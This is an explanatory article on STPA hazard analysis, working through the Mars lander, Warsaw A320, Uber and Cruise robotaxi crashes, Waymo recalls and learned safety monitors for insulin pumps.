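| Unsafe process behaviour | The engines receive no shutdown command but stop anyway | The reversers receive the command but do not open |

In the last two rows the controller acts correctly, so a constraint on it would not prevent the accident. For example, another computer might send the shutdown command, an earlier command might arrive late, or the engines might run out of fuel.

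The Warsaw accident is a case of unsafe feedback. The aircraft was on the runway and no sensor had failed, but the controller could not distinguish a light landing from flight using the load reading from the left leg.

The lander is harder to classify. At 1,500 metres the feedback was unsafe, because the sensors signalled a touchdown while the lander was still in the air. At 40 metres, when the computer commanded the shutdown, the sensors correctly showed no contact but the computer acted on an old value, which is unsafe controller behaviour. Thomas analyses the example under both classes. Under unsafe controller behaviour, he derives the requirement that the software must prevent a shutdown unless there is an active landing indication, and notes that the real software lacked it. Under unsafe feedback, he suggests filtering out brief signals or not monitoring the sensors so early. An analyst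 could therefore have reached a useful remedy from either class.

### Asking why the controller would decide this

The table does not yet give an engineer much to fix. To find the causes of unsafe controller behaviour, Thomas assumes that the controller issues the UCA and that one of its inputs correctly shows the context. In this case, the computer stops the engines in the air even though the touchdown sensors correctly indicate that the lander is still in the air. The analyst then asks why the controller would make this decision. Another input may be wrong or may override the correct one.

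On one real project, experts on the system answered this question in under 15 minutes. For a more thorough search, Thomas provides a general model of a controller, which tells the analyst where to look. For the lander, the questions could be:

- **Responsibilities:** Does the computer have another duty that would require it to stop the engines?
- **Control algorithm:** Does it have a fallback rule that stops them?
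- **Beliefs:** What would its process model have to contain? In this case, that a leg has touched the ground.
- **Belief updates:** How did that value get there, and why did the computer not correct it?
- **Modes:** Does the computer handle its sensors differently after a fault?
- **Other inputs:** Could another signal outweigh the touchdown sensors?

Thomas breaks belief updates down further into the same four types as UCAs. The controller may fail to update a belief, update it wrongly, update it at the wrong time, or stop updating it too soon or too late. A belief may also be a default value from before any feedback arrived. The lander's computer updated its belief wrongly when the legs unfolded, then failed to update it when the sensors switched off. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) pairs these faults with faults in the feedback. For example, if an update is late,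 the analyst looks for a delayed signal.

He also imagines a computer that stops using the touchdown sensors if it detects any fault during the descent. Possible remedies include a way to clear the fault, a rule that accepts agreement between two of the three sensors, and the use of the radar altimeter as a backup.

The search inside the controller ends once the analyst knows which input would produce the command. To find out why that input would occur, Thomas turns to the feedback and applies the same technique to the sensor. The sensor is working but outputs "touchdown" while the lander is in the air. In his simplified description the sensor responds to vibration, so its input must be vibration above some level. The analyst can then ask the leg designers what could shake a footpad in the air, and they might mention the parachute opening or the legs unfolding. Nobody has to think of a broken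 part to find these causes, and no part had to break on the lander.

### The evidence for the four classes

Thomas lists 14 applications from 2016 to 2024, in nuclear power, space, aviation, cars and software. He reports that every one found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked, including serious flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification.

The slides do not describe a controlled comparison, in which separate teams would analyse the same system for the same length of time, with and without the four classes. Some of the new findings may have emerged just because capable people took a second look. At least 11 of the 14 entries name Thomas or MIT, so most of the evidence comes from the method's developers and their students. Thomas acknowledges that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and he does not know whether it takes longer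 to carry out.

The lander is weaker evidence for the method than it first appears. Thomas writes that the safety assessment overlooked the missing requirement because it relied on methods for finding failures, such as fault tree analysis. But JPL reports that after another Mars spacecraft was lost that September, more than 50 of its experts drew up a fault tree before the landing, and that the tree included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin then described the software's design and testing to the experts, which left them with no concerns.

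Somebody had therefore thought of the right scenario, but nobody had successfully checked the program against it. Thomas's requirement might have helped, because it is specific enough for a reviewer to look for the code that meets it. However, such a requirement is easier to write after the accident.

Fault trees can also help engineers find faulty logic. While investigating the loss, engineers found a second error, in software that should have switched to a backup radio receiver if no commands arrived. After landing, the software would not start its countdown to the switch until a command had arrived, even if the receiver had already failed. Reviews before launch had missed the error. JPL credits a fault tree with prompting the engineers to examine that part of the program.

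### When nobody can read the program

If engineers replaced the lander's touchdown software with a trained neural network, an analyst could still write the same scenarios in all four classes, because they refer only to the lander's true position, the sensor signals, the commands and the engines, all of which are observable from outside the network. The causes of unsafe feedback, unsafe control execution and unsafe process behaviour also lie outside the network, so the analyst could investigate those in the usual way.

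Unsafe controller behaviour is the difficult class, as with the imagined neural-network Autobrake. The investigators could explain the lander's decision because its touchdown logic had six named variables that they could follow through a flow chart, but an opaque network has no such list of variables.

Testers can still apply Thomas's question by giving the network an input that correctly shows the lander in the air and checking whether the network commands a shutdown. If it does, they have found a dangerous behaviour, though not its cause. Otherwise, they know only that it didn't command a shutdown in the cases they tried.

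Such a test would have missed the fault in the real lander. If testers had started a simulation at 40 metres with the stored values cleared and all three sensors off, the software would have kept the engines running. The dangerous value was stored much earlier in the descent, when the legs unfolded. To find the fault from outside, testers would have had to run the whole sequence with the false signals included, so they would already have needed to know about those signals. The same problem applies to any network that retains information from earlier inputs.

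If a controller has no readable process model, analysts may be able to find a substitute, for instance by inferring from a network's internal activity what it has registered. They would then have to show that the inferred belief affects the command. For the lander, analysts could see that connection in the program.

### What the pilots took to be true

Engineers cannot look up a pilot's beliefs either. In her MIT thesis *Engineering for Humans* (2017), Megan France extended STPA to give analysts more guidance on human controllers. She separates how a person chooses an action, what the person believes, and how those beliefs arose. She divides the beliefs into those about the current state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment. Her case study is automated parking. A driver might know, for example, that the parking system is on but wrongly expect it to brake for an obstacle.

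The same categories can organise what the Warsaw commission found out about the crew:

| Part of the pilots' mental model | What the evidence suggests | How the belief may have arisen |
|---|---|---|
| State of the aircraft | They thought the wheels on both sides were on the runway | They felt the right wheels touch down |
| Behaviour of the aircraft | They expected the brakes to work | Brakes normally work after a touchdown |
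| Environment | They did not treat the tailwind as a reason to abandon the landing | The tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right, using delayed data |

The commission inferred the pilots' mistake about the wheels from what they did next. The evidence about the wind is less clear. The cockpit display showed the tailwind, and the pilots talked about the wind changing, so they may have noticed it and misjudged its importance. In France's terms, the fault could lie in their beliefs or in how they chose an action, and the commission did not determine which.

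Once an analyst has written down that a pilot could mistake contact on one side for a full landing, a designer may not need to know more to consider a cockpit signal that shows which landing gear legs have registered contact. That signal would help any pilot who made the mistake. France's categories are useful here because people form expectations about a machine's state, behaviour and surroundings, and investigators can ask them about those expectations. A trained network may not divide up its information in this way, so an analyst would need evidence that the categories fit before applying them to one.

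## Two self-driving car crashes: situations the software did not represent

The Mars lander and the A320 each had a variable for whether the craft was on the ground, and only its value was wrong. A self-driving car must track much more, including every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and where each is likely to go. Its process model can hold a wrong value, for example when the software classifies a person as a vehicle. The model can also have no way to represent what is happening, and then a more accurate sensor will not help. Crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023 involved both problems, and investigators published enough detail to distinguish one problem from the other.

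In each car the controller was the automated driving system, the software that steers, brakes and accelerates. One hazard covers both crashes:

- H-1: the car does not keep a safe distance from a person

### Tempe: nine readings in 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A test operator in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from data the car recorded.

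Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". To predict where an object would go, it combined a typical goal for that class with the object's tracking history, the positions it had already recorded. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of following the lane. Three features of this design mattered in Tempe:

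- When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the tracking history.
- Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.
- Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software might still predict that they would cross, based on their measured speed, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

The woman was walking from the median on the car's left towards the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

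| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
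| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the car's lane would stay clear. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When it kept the same class long enough to build a new history of her movement, it combined that history with the assumption that her goal was to follow the left lane. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking in, but within 0.3 seconds that maneuver was no longer possible.

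The software registered an emergency only then, and it was programmed not to brake for the next second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the operator a chance to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and started to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

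The operator had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. As with Autobrake, though, the chance of a human rescue does not take the UCA off the list:

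> Automated driving system does not provide Brake command while a person is crossing into the car's path [H-1]

The delay belongs to a second UCA, in which the system brakes too late when a collision with a person is imminent.

### Would the right class have been enough?

One way to distinguish a misperception from a gap in the process model is to ask what the controller would have done with the correct reading. If the software had classified the woman as a pedestrian instead of a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, it would have discarded her tracking history because her class had changed. With no crosswalk nearby, it would also have assigned her no goal. It would therefore have treated her as standing still in the next lane.

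If the software had then kept the correct class, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but it had little time to do so. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly the braking could increase. By a rough calculation, a car within those limits had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of her. The car might therefore have stopped in time if the software had classified her correctly early on and kept that class, but a single correct reading would not have been enough.

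The NTSB gives more weight to the gap. It writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. But it describes the software as using crosswalks to predict a pedestrian's goal, and does not explain why they would affect classification. On either reading, the process model did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and it did not keep an object's movement history when the object's class changed.

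Uber added both after the crash. It also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. That version also recognised her as a pedestrian, which the original software never did, so the simulation cannot show how much the new goal alone contributed.

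The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

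### San Francisco: pulling over with a person beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it commissioned from a law firm, along with an engineering analysis by the consulting firm Exponent. Both excluded safety engineering practices. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and draws the safety lessons.

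The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
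| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

By the time the Nissan reached the woman, the robotaxi's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. But the software used those predictions only to check whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. It did not check whether they might hit each other, or where she might end up if they did.

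Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

After the impact, the robotaxi's behaviour depended on what it had hit and where. As a sensible precaution, the software treated anything except a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable person. It had lost track of the woman just before the impact, but Cruise's consultants found that this did not affect how it classified what it had hit.

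The software classified the impact as front, rear, left or right using the tracked position of the object just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane and stops.

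The car was in the outermost lane, but the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body was obstructing the car, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. The car finally stopped because the software registered this as a vehicle fault. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

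The UCA is short:

> Automated driving system provides Pull-over command while a person is beneath the car [H-1]

An analyst could also write it as a brake command that stops too soon.

Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to make the car safer by taking it out of traffic after a problem. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the option with the lowest risk. Staying put was the only safe choice after this collision, although it may well be dangerous for a robotaxi with a flat tyre in a busy lane. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic influenced the design.

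People analysing a safety manoeuvre naturally ask what happens if the car fails to carry it out, but can overlook when carrying it out would cause harm. Cruise's designers had considered collisions and chosen different responses to them, but the published protocol does not cover a person who is still under the car.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for such staff and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath.

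### A wrong side and a missing position

Exponent identified the software's error about the impact location as the root cause of the dragging. Unlike in Tempe, correcting a single reading would have changed the outcome. If the software had recorded a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and the car would have stayed where it was.

The danger would still exist in other collisions. If a robotaxi hit a cyclist from the side and the cyclist fell under its rear wheels, the software would correctly record a side impact and pull over. It would do the same if the cyclist landed safely on the pavement. The software treats the two situations alike although they need opposite actions, as the door controller did with the two stopped trains when it had no variable for an emergency. Cruise redacted much of the engineering analysis, so the software may have had further checks, but none kept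 the car still that night.

| | Wrong value | What the process model could not express | Would the right value have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | A pedestrian classed as a vehicle, bicycle or "other" | Crossing as a goal away from a crosswalk, and movement that carries over when the class changes | Perhaps, if the class had stayed correct |
| San Francisco, before the impact | Tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent | A collision between two other road users | Only if the car had braked the moment she landed in its lane |
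| San Francisco, after the impact | A side impact instead of a frontal one | A person beneath the car | Yes in this crash, but not after a real side impact |

This difference affects the remedy. A better sensor near the front bumper might have corrected the impact location in San Francisco, but it would not help the cyclist, because the software would have no way to represent a person under the car.

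### What an analyst could have listed beforehand

An accident report makes the right unsafe control action (UCA) easy to write, so a fairer test is whether an analyst could have identified it from the hazard and the facts available before the accident.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber knew that its test cars would meet jaywalkers, but its software had no explicit goal for that situation. Uber trained its operators on a closed course to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies as pedestrians. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, and Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. An analyst who asked where people cross roads would have found this context, but one who copied the contexts from the software's own categories might have written "pedestrian at a crosswalk" and missed it.

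The San Francisco crash is a less clear case. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an incident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Their objection would be fair if an analyst had needed to foresee the Nissan, the throw and the raised leg, but the UCA includes none of these. The analyst only needed to ask where a person might be after the car has hit them, and "underneath" is one of a few possible answers.

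Some information relevant to that question was already available. In 2017, federal guidance listed the behaviour of automated cars after a crash among 12 safety topics for developers to address. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, published four years before the San Francisco crash, records that the SUV made contact with the pedestrian a second time after the first impact.

STPA might not have prevented the dragging. An analyst would have listed many other contexts too, with no reason to treat this one as the most urgent. The resulting constraint, that the car stay still after hitting a person, would also have conflicted with the wish to clear the road quickly, and managers might have rejected it. It is even harder to argue that an analyst would have foreseen the failure to brake when the Nissan hit the woman. An analyst could derive that failure from H-1 by asking how a person might suddenly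 enter the lane, but few would think of another vehicle throwing somebody there.

An analyst who knows the hazard and how cars generally work can write down the unsafe actions in both crashes, but needs access to the software to explain them.

| Unsafe control action, from the hazard and the car's commands | Cause, from knowledge of the software |
|---|---|
| The car does not brake for a person crossing away from a crosswalk | A change of class discards the person's earlier positions |
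| The car brakes too late when a collision is imminent | The software withholds braking for one second |
| The car moves off with a person beneath it | A side impact triggers a pull-over, and a map error rules out the current position |

An outsider could write everything in the left-hand column, but would have to know that the "pull over" function exists to name it as a command that the car gives itself after a collision. Without this knowledge, the outsider could still write "moves off", which leads to the same constraint but does not identify the function Cruise should change.

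### School buses and flood water

More recent robotaxi cases involve Waymo. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

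Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The problem began after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. The software could then classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

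These cars had a variable for the school bus, since they stopped or were stopping for it. Their software also wrongly represented them as being in the way, and its control algorithm ranked moving aside above staying still. Waymo's correction reversed that ranking. Fleming and Leveson had earlier found a similar conflict between two duties of air traffic controllers, and they also resolved it by deciding which duty came first.

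The UCA, driving on while a school bus has its stop arm out, was the same before and after the August release. The release changed only its causes, by altering a different part of the software. A list of unsafe actions can therefore stay valid through many software updates, but analysts need to review the loss scenarios after each one.

Another cause, incorrect feedback from a person, appeared after Waymo had updated every affected car. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and queried a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

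In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents happened after the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026.

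A recall over flooded roads involved a process model that held the relevant information and a control algorithm that responded to it too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. An analyst who checked only whether the software had a variable for flood water would have missed the problem.

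Waymo's interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles narrowed their operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they may drive, without changing that response. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This protects passengers only to the extent that Waymo can predict where roads will flood. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed its report in May.

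## Insulin pumps: learning from data when a dose is unsafe

A dose of insulin may lower one person's blood sugar far more than another's, and may act differently on the same person in the morning and at night. Engineers therefore cannot measure its effect once and use the figure for every patient, as they can with the braking of a particular car model. An analyst knows that raising the dose is dangerous when blood sugar is already low and falling, but not at what point this becomes dangerous for a particular patient.

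In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) use hazard analysis to define the form of each unsafe control action, then learn its limits from simulated patient data. A run-time monitor uses the resulting rules to check each command before the pump carries it out.

### What the controller has to keep track of

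People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an artificial pancreas, a sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates the dose and a pump delivers it, typically every five minutes. The usual safe range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Low glucose can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, while high glucose damages tissue and in extreme cases also kills.

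Insulin takes hours to act, so the controller must allow for the insulin from earlier doses that is still active, called "insulin on board". No sensor measures this amount, so the controller calculates it from the record of past doses, and the result can be wrong. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2022) lists a recall of a pump that, after about two months of use, could fail to subtract the right amount of active insulin when suggesting a new dose.

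### Rules with blanks in them

The 2021 analysis starts from two hazards:

- H-1: the patient receives too much insulin
- H-2: the patient receives too little insulin

The variables are glucose, insulin on board and the rate at which each is changing. The controller can increase, decrease, keep or stop the insulin. As with the train doors, the analysts combine every context with every command and pick out the dangerous combinations. If glucose can be above or below its target, and glucose and insulin on board can each be rising, steady or falling, there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 contexts, which give 72 combinations with the four commands. Zhou and colleagues end up with 12 rules.

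Most of the rules also need a limit on the amount of active insulin, which the analysts do not know. They write it as a parameter, β. The sixth rule forbids an increase when glucose is below target and falling, and active insulin is rising and already above β₆:

> G[t₀, tₑ] ((BG < BGT ∧ BG′ < 0 ∧ IOB′ > 0 ∧ IOB > β₆) ⇒ ¬u₂)

This is signal temporal logic, a language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. The symbols have these meanings:

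- G[t₀, tₑ]: the rule holds at every moment from the start of operation, t₀, to the end, tₑ
- BG and BGT: blood glucose and its target
- IOB: insulin on board
- BG′ and IOB′: the rates at which glucose and insulin on board are changing
- β₆: the unknown limit
- ∧, ⇒ and ¬: "and", "implies" and "not"
- u₂: the command to increase insulin

The analysts' judgement still shapes the list. For example, none of the 12 rules forbids increasing insulin when glucose is below target and steady, unless glucose is so low that another rule requires the pump to stop.

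### Filling in the blanks

To find β₆ for one patient, the team simulates the patient and the controller together and corrupts the controller's values so that some runs become dangerous. The team identifies these runs with a standard risk index calculated from the glucose readings, then looks for a limit that would have caught the dangerous commands without being much lower than necessary.

For each dangerous case, let r = IOB − β₆. If r is negative, the patient's active insulin was below the limit and the rule would have missed the case. The fit requires r to be at least zero and minimises the average of this penalty:

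> e⁻ʳ + r − 1 / (1 + e⁻²ʳ)

The penalty for setting the limit one unit too high (r = −1) is about 1.60, more than three times the penalty of about 0.49 for setting it one unit too low (r = 1).

In an example with invented numbers, a patient's target is 110 mg/dL, and three simulated runs became dangerous after the controller increased insulin while glucose was below target and falling and active insulin was rising. Active insulin was 2.4, 2.9 and 3.5 units in the three runs. The limit, β₆, cannot be above 2.4 units, or the rule would miss the first run, and the penalty keeps it close to that value, so the fit gives about 2.4 units.

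One night the patient's glucose is 95 and falling, active insulin is 3.0 units and rising, and a fault makes the controller command more insulin. All four conditions hold, so the monitor blocks the command and sets insulin delivery to zero. With 1.8 units of active insulin, it would have allowed the command.

In this example, the lowest dangerous case in the simulated runs determines the limit. If an increase at 2.0 units could also harm the patient but no run included it, the monitor would allow that increase.

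The monitor needs only the sensor readings and the commands, so it could supervise a trained neural network as easily as a written program. The analyst does not have to read the controller's process model. But the variables and limits in the monitor's rules are themselves a process model, which can also be incomplete.

### Twenty virtual patients

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor with two simulators. They paired Glucosym, which has models of ten real adults, with OpenAPS, a controller that some patients use at home. They used the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for testing before clinical trials, to simulate ten more patients with a different controller. Each run covered about 12 hours, as if the patient had eaten dinner and gone to bed, with no further meals or exercise.

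The team injected 882 faults per patient, one per run, for a total of 17,640 runs. Some faults set a value to zero or to its maximum, and others froze it or added an error. About 34% of the runs in Glucosym and 39% in UVA-Padova became hazardous. Among the ten Glucosym patients, the share of hazardous runs ranged from 6.7% to 92.4%, which is a strong reason not to give every patient the same limits.

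The table compares the monitors by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of hazards the monitor caught. A perfect score is 1. The team also let four of the monitors correct the insulin dose, to measure how many hazards they prevented and how many new ones they caused through false alarms.

| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova | Hazards prevented | New hazards |
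|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prediction from a model of the body | 0.73 | 0.96 | 4.3% | 123 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 | 40.3% | 227 |
| Simple neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 | 39.0% | 177 |
| Neural network with memory | 0.88 | 0.94 | Not tested | Not tested |
| The 12 rules without learned limits | 0.84 | 0.87 | Not tested | Not tested |
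| The 12 rules with learned limits | 0.97 | 0.98 | 54.0% | 8 |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence for learning the limits, because the two monitors use the same logic. The complete monitor also gave about two hours' warning on average. Its false alarm rate was at most about 1% when counted by five-minute step, but 12% in one simulator and 10% in the other when counted by run. The per-run rate is probably closer to what a sleeping patient would notice.

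Two hours' warning still prevented only about half of the hazards. A pump can add insulin but can't remove it, so stopping the pump may not be enough once a large dose is in the body. The correction was also crude, because the monitor ordered a fixed maximum dose whenever it predicted too little insulin. The team chose this so that all the monitors could use the same method.

For three patients whose results the team reports separately, limits learned from other people missed 21% to 28% of hazards, while the patient's own limits missed 0% to 2%. Including faults in the training data also mattered, because limits learned only from runs without faults gave no alarm in 9% of hazardous runs. The main results come from training and testing on the same kinds of faults, so they do not show how well the monitor would work on a kind of fault that nobody had simulated.

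### Exercise and other missing variables

Learning can set the limit in a rule but cannot add a variable that the analysts left out, such as exercise. Exercise can lower glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes often reduce their insulin beforehand. The ninth rule forbids stopping the insulin when glucose is above target and active insulin is below a learned limit. This makes sense for someone asleep, but a person about to go for a run may have the same readings and need the insulin to stop.

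No value of the limit is right for both people. If the simulations include only sleepers, the monitor will overrule the runner's controller and may order more insulin. If they also include runners, the fitted limit will be a compromise between two situations that the rule cannot distinguish. More data would not fix this, just as it would not have fixed the door controller that had no variable for an emergency.

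The monitor also depends on the glucose sensor. Zhou and colleagues assume that its readings are correct or that another system has already caught any errors. One of the recalls in their 2022 paper involved a sensor that could read too high in patients taking the drug hydroxyurea. A controller using that sensor might give too much insulin, and a monitor using the same readings would not detect the error. Of Thomas's four classes of scenario, the monitor handles unsafe controller behaviour well but is weak against unsafe feedback.

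Researchers can sometimes infer a missing variable from the signals. Many of these systems require patients to announce their meals, and patients may forget. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, try to detect unannounced meals from the relationship between glucose and insulin. They convert this relationship into images, which they classify separately for each patient. They used recordings of real snacks that patients had eaten without an extra dose. The recordings covered only 55 snacks from five people, although the researchers produced 1,555 images from them. They also had to know in advance that unannounced meals were a problem.

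### Simulated patients and real ones

Learning a patient's limits requires examples of that patient in danger, and collecting them by giving the patient wrong doses would be unethical. The method therefore needs a simulation of the patient, and the limits can only be as accurate as that simulation.

The 2022 testbed paper gives some idea of how well simulated patients match real ones. It took five of the 168 patients in a six-month clinical trial, fitted a simulated copy of each to ten days of recorded data, and gave the copies the same insulin the real people had received. In one example, the simulated glucose followed the real glucose well for six hours and then drifted away over the next six. The paper attributes the drift to unpredictable activity and food.

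The copies in the UVA-Padova simulator also reproduced very high and very low glucose readings poorly. This is a serious weakness for learning safety limits, because the limits depend on these dangerous cases. The paper suggests that the simulator was harder to fit to a patient because its model is more complex.

When the team let controllers choose the doses, simulated patients spent 93% of the time in the safe range with the Glucosym simulator and OpenAPS controller, and 79% with the other pair. The real patients spent 66% of the time in that range. The team credits better control for much of the difference, but the simulations also left out much of daily life, and the team lists modeling meals and activity as future work.

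Later papers use more real data, but only to check predictions. *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, extends the 2021 work and reports that its approach was also effective on data from the 168-patient trial. Recorded data can show whether a monitor would have raised an alarm at the right time, but not what would have happened if the monitor had changed the dose.

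*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) replaces the crude correction with a planned series of doses. The system forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead, works out a safe path back to the target and calculates the doses needed to follow it. In simulation it successfully handled 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for a version that used only rules, and it caused no new ones. On two sets of real patient data, the forecasts were typically off by 6 to 8 mg/dL. The team could not test the rest of the system on such data because the recordings rarely included hazards, and testing it on patients would have put them at risk. They also say the models need retraining when the patient's body, surroundings or equipment settings change.

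*Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O* reconstructs a model of an artificial pancreas already in use from its recorded inputs and outputs, then checks that model for safety. Unlike the simulated copies, which represent the patient, this model represents the device, so it helps an analyst who doesn't know how the device sets insulin doses.

### Forecasts and hand-set limits

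Differences between patients are also a problem for controllers that learn by trial and error. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight training methods meant to keep a controller within safety limits. They trained each controller on one virtual patient and tested it on nine others. Time in the safe range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the methods, and the eighth did badly on every patient, including the one used for training.

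The study then added a check that adapts its forecasts to the current patient. It predicts the effect of several possible doses and makes the controller less likely to choose a dangerous one. In virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, the check raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the controllers and made almost no difference for the other two.

A simpler check with fixed limits often made matters worse. It responded to high glucose with too much insulin, then responded to the resulting low glucose by recommending food, which raised glucose again. This result supports Zhou and colleagues' finding that a limit suited to one patient can fail another. The result does not count against their method, because the check did not use the personal limits that their method learns.

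Low glucose begins at 70 mg/dL, but Kwon and colleagues' check uses a limit of 80 to allow for errors. They also prove that if there is at least a 95% chance that the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, a dose that passes the check has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose at 70 or above for as long as the forecast runs.

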